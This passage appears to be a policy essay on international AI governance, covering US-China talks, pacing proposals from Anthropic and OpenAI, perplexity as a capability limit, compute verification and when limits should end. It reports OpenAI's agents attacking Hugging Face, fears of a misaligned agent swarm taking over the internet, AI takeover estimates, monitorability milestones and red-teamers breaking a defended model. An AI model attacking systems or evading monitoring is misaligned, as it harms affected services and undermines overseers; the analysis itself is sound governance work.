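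The United Nations has created something similar with a broader membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Six months later it appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. American and Chinese scientists sit on the panel, but as individuals. The panel covers only non-military AI and cannot tell governments what to do. Despite these limits, the American delegation objected that the UN was overreaching.

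In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the country's own international body, a World AI Cooperation Organisation probably based in Shanghai, and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. It is unclear whether these partnerships are part of the proposed organisation. Roytburg describes China as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI, so its partners may receive AI models, whereas the UN offers them reports and meetings.

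Poorer countries could gain a good deal from this, but cooperation with them can also be a way of competing with the United States. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the September talks because the 28 partnerships, among other things, made it fear that China was getting ahead. American officials would surely dispute this flattering account, but it suggests that at least some people in China see the partnerships partly as a move against the United States.

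### What rivals share and what only allies share

The table shows where the two leading countries stand on each arrangement.

| | United States | China | What participants share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bilateral dialogue and incident channel** | Member | Member | Views on risk; in future, warnings |
| **Understanding on military decisions** | Agreed, by Bessent's account | Agreed, by Bessent's account | An unwritten limit on how they use AI |
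| **Network of AI institutes** | Member | Outside | Test methods and joint tests |
| **International AI Safety Report** | Endorsed the first edition, not the second | Nominated an adviser | Reviews of published evidence |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | Voted against the panel | In favour | Scientific assessments and discussion |
| **World AI Cooperation Organisation** | Outside | Founder | Not settled |
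| **European Future AI Initiative** | Outside, though AMD is a partner | Outside | Computing power, money and research |

The rivals have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Their scientists have also worked on the same assessments and, in Singapore, on the same research priorities. None of this requires either country to give the other technology or to slow down. Only friendly countries have cooperated in ways that use scarce resources or reveal how they work, such as testing models together, funding the same safety research and pooling computing power. In the table, the arrangements in which participants share the most exclude China.

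No group of governments, allied or rival, has agreed to limit how fast AI advances. The companies that slowed down in 2026 did so on their own, and the leading American developers kept releasing major models between the September and November summits. The talks may have prevented something worse, such as a secret crash programme in either country, but there is no evidence that they did. At most, they have given Trump's "joint guardrails" a starting point. Officials who have agreed on what counts as an incident, and have seen the other side report one honestly, would be better placed to negotiate a limit that requires them to give something up.

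## What rules could keep joint work from feeding the race?

A joint programme can feed the race if its members use what they share to compete with one another, or if outsiders hurry to catch up. Several proposed safeguards address these dangers. In 2026, employees and executives of AI companies also proposed ways to slow every leading developer, inside or outside a joint programme. Any such rules need a way to check compliance and a sensible way to decide when to end the limits.

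### Safeguards for a joint programme

The simplest safeguard is a limit on training outside the programme, as in MAGIC and the Intelsat plan. It stops members from using shared methods to race one another at the frontier, though they can still improve smaller models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computing power would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed each year, as in the earlier example, a developer could stay under a fixed cap for five years and still train a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start.

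A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power went into it. The members agree in advance on a level of some dangerous skill, such as automating AI research, and test each new model for it. If a model reaches that level, its developer must stop training or deploying it until the developer can show that the safeguards are adequate. In a race without such a rule, those who want to stop usually have to show that the model is dangerous. But somebody has to define the level, measure the skill and judge the evidence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 framework for governing frontier AI specified these parts much less fully than its plan to override state AI laws, and left policymakers to work out much of what was missing.

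Outside evaluators working inside each laboratory could check whether members keep their promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. They would report incidents and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz finds that neither has given them the same access as an employee, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. In a programme that included rivals, an evaluator from another country would learn valuable methods through the work.

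Shared models also need strong security, which a programme could provide by letting members run approved experiments only on its own machines. Security has to cover more than the weights. InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants the United States to protect companies' confidential algorithms and act against distillation. To prevent distillation by its own members, a programme would have to monitor how they used the shared model.

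If safety and capability staff had separate access, members could share one kind of work without the other. Safety researchers might inspect a model's internal workings, while capability researchers saw only the findings that reviewers had cleared. Anthropic's 14-day wait similarly exempts safety work, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Reviewers from several countries would be more independent, but the history of RLHF suggests that they would sometimes misjudge which findings were safe to pass on. The programme might also need a waiting period for staff who moved from safety to capability work.

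Finally, a programme can offer benefits to countries that stay out of the race, as the Intelsat plan does with equity and access to models. The offer works best if the benefits arrive steadily, because the country can then see that the programme is keeping its word, and the programme can stop them if the country starts racing. Access to advanced models is probably the most attractive benefit, but the recipient could train its own models to imitate their outputs. Medicines and cheap computing for ordinary uses would carry less risk, though they may not satisfy a government that fears for its security.

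### The pacing proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American. It said the leading laboratories would need to join and credibly show that they had slowed down. Anthropic gave few specifics. That month Amodei also called for binding regulation like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with technical testing of frontier models similar to that of aircraft.

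In July employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, using a car to explain how pacing differs from pausing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the rocket off. Eth thought almost all the signatories wanted better chatbots and scientific tools but didn't want superintelligence in 2027. Another commenter there admitted having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

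Amodei adopted the phrase in September for his three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He said companies would find some forms of coordination legally difficult without government support, presumably because of competition law. In his second essay, he described the third step as seeking to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

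That essay, published on 30 November, outlined an American law with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
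- The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would matter most if AI learned to build its successors quickly. Even if a model could build its successor in a day, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 24. But the rule does not limit how much each generation improves. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are still too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

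A law that covered only American companies could also use up their lead over China. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, two waits would delay American companies by about six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of that lead. He is counting on export controls to slow China in the meantime.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed two principles for common standards. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, since even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.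 Amodei's waiting period would be set by the calendar, while the wait under OpenAI's principles could last a day or years, depending on how quickly a developer met the standard.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, made the most urgent case for slowing down in three public lectures earlier in November. He thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly an even chance of an AI takeover, although he stresses that any such estimate is subjective. According to Christiano and Wiblin, developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later. His third lecture covers the measures this would take, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. If he is right that nobody could yet stop in time,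 racing until the danger becomes obvious is much riskier than it looks, because the measures needed to stop also take time to put in place.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A limit on capability needs a measure that different developers can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested one on 22 November. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next in a passage of *N* tokens, then

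log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms. The table shows OpenAI's scores, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them, and the constant probability that would produce each one.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What OpenAI saw or expects |
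|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative skills in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative skills, as yet unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in what models can do, though nobody knew in advance which skills would appear at which score. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. The milestone could be a successor to the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He has not proposed a figure for the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

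Pachocki himself warns that the scores are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −120 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their scores are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model seems close to the range where Pachocki expects new dangers, though it predicts the text no better than the first. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on which text to use for the test.

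Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its score, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score would have barely slowed OpenAI in those years. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training, which the score does not measure.

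Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could achieve, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, and small measurement errors will matter more. Still, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. This seems right for a limit on the first stage of training, but a limit on overall capability would also need direct tests of dangerous skills.

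OpenAI took some competitive risk by publishing its scores, but developers couldn't keep to a common limit without such disclosure.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors can count the equipment for a very large training run, but the lower the limit on runs, the more places they have to search. On the earlier assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts, so together they would need about 225 megawatts before cooling. Chip sales, power connections and cooling equipment would help inspectors find such a site. A run of 10²⁴ operations, MAGIC's limit, would need only about 320 chips over the same period, and those would fit in one large room.

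Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, because the same machines can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had done, or devices that measured it without revealing the model or its data. A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it among sites or describing it as several smaller ones.

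Better algorithms are the hardest thing to detect. A few small experiments may show a researcher how to halve the cost of training, and the result may be a page of code that anyone can memorise or hide. Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice such progress, as METR did at Anthropic, by studying internal data and interviewing staff. But Anthropic invited METR, and a government that feared espionage would probably rather let foreigners count its chips than read its researchers' notes.

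Verification today is most advanced for computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. Finke would like to restrict dangerous capabilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, but observes that nobody has defined capability limits that a determined developer couldn't evade. Inspectors therefore still have no equivalent of the single figure that both sides measured in 1988.

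### When should the limits end?

Most people who propose limits on AI want to lift them eventually, because AI could bring large benefits. In a paper he presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke asks what should trigger lifting them. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI. The cap rises when they meet a *relaxation condition*.

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found little guidance on when an agreement should end. None of them defined a success that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave. He therefore rated possible conditions for ending an agreement on how accurately they would track the danger and how easily members could verify them, and also on sovereignty and precedent. The table shows some of his ratings.

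| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date for lifting the limits is easy to check, but developers could use the wait to prepare to race once it arrived. If lifting the limits depended on having no incidents, anyone who wanted to keep them would be tempted to cause one. An incident-free period under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen after they were lifted, so even a medium rating for accuracy seems too high.

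Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for raising the cap because it concerns the danger itself, but members would have to define it. They could test for it by paying people to try to make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a system on which no tester succeeded in all ten test cases during 3,000 hours of such attempts. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Members who had accepted the first result as proof would have raised the cap too soon.

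Finke would impose the cap immediately and give a new organisation five years to draft the conditions for raising it, because nobody can yet write good ones. He adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem before committing to particular cuts. He puts the cap first because AI is moving much faster. If the AI agreement's members couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend it by two years or end it.

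Members could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The rule protects members from outsiders but gives them little time to prepare if a powerful member leaves. A government that wants to race could also exploit the five-year deadline. If every member has to agree to the new conditions or to an extension, that government can refuse until the agreement expires. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would make stalling harder but might deter governments outside the group from signing.

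One condition Finke considers for raising the cap is a global development project. Even if the project ended the competition between companies, its members would still have to decide when a more powerful system was safe enough to build. They would need thresholds and a way to judge the evidence, though they could work these out in much better circumstances. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the cap could rise, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out.

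### Objections to limits

Many people doubt that anyone can slow the race but think it can still be made safer. Amodei's "Race to the Top" shows how this might work. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects some candidates name such practices mainly to fit in. Competition over reputation can spread practices that are easy to adopt. It is less likely to make a company give up several months of its lead, which is probably why Amodei now wants laws as well.

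Others think rivals don't need to trust one another if they can enforce the limits. In one design Finke describes, the members would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would make cheating much less attractive, but it would also let a country shut down a rival's AI during an unrelated dispute. China would have to believe that American-designed chips had no hidden controls, and both countries would have to account for older chips that worked without keys. So the members would still need to trust the hardware and whoever inspected it. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet, so reputation would be the main reason to comply.

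A third group fears that limits would entrench today's leaders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. A large company can afford audits and safety cases more easily than a new one can. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that regulators can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval.

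Whether a limit helps the leading developers depends partly on what it restricts. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets its followers catch up. That is fairer to newcomers, but several developers could then be tied when the ceiling rose, which is the most dangerous starting point in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A cap on computing power, by contrast, would tend to preserve the advantage of whoever had the best algorithms.

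Companies' lobbying is also a reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to prioritise his five principles, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's response to the next strong bill will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay or its support for the earlier draft.

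The Trump administration rejects international controls and has been reluctant to regulate AI at home, arguing that strict rules would let China catch up. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is smaller than he thinks, the case for a limit that binds both countries is stronger, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

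American AI policy may soon change. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have backed calls for AI legislation, although the White House may resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Congress could require American companies to admit evaluators or wait between models. But it can't negotiate with China on the president's behalf, so an international limit before January 2029 would probably need Trump's support.
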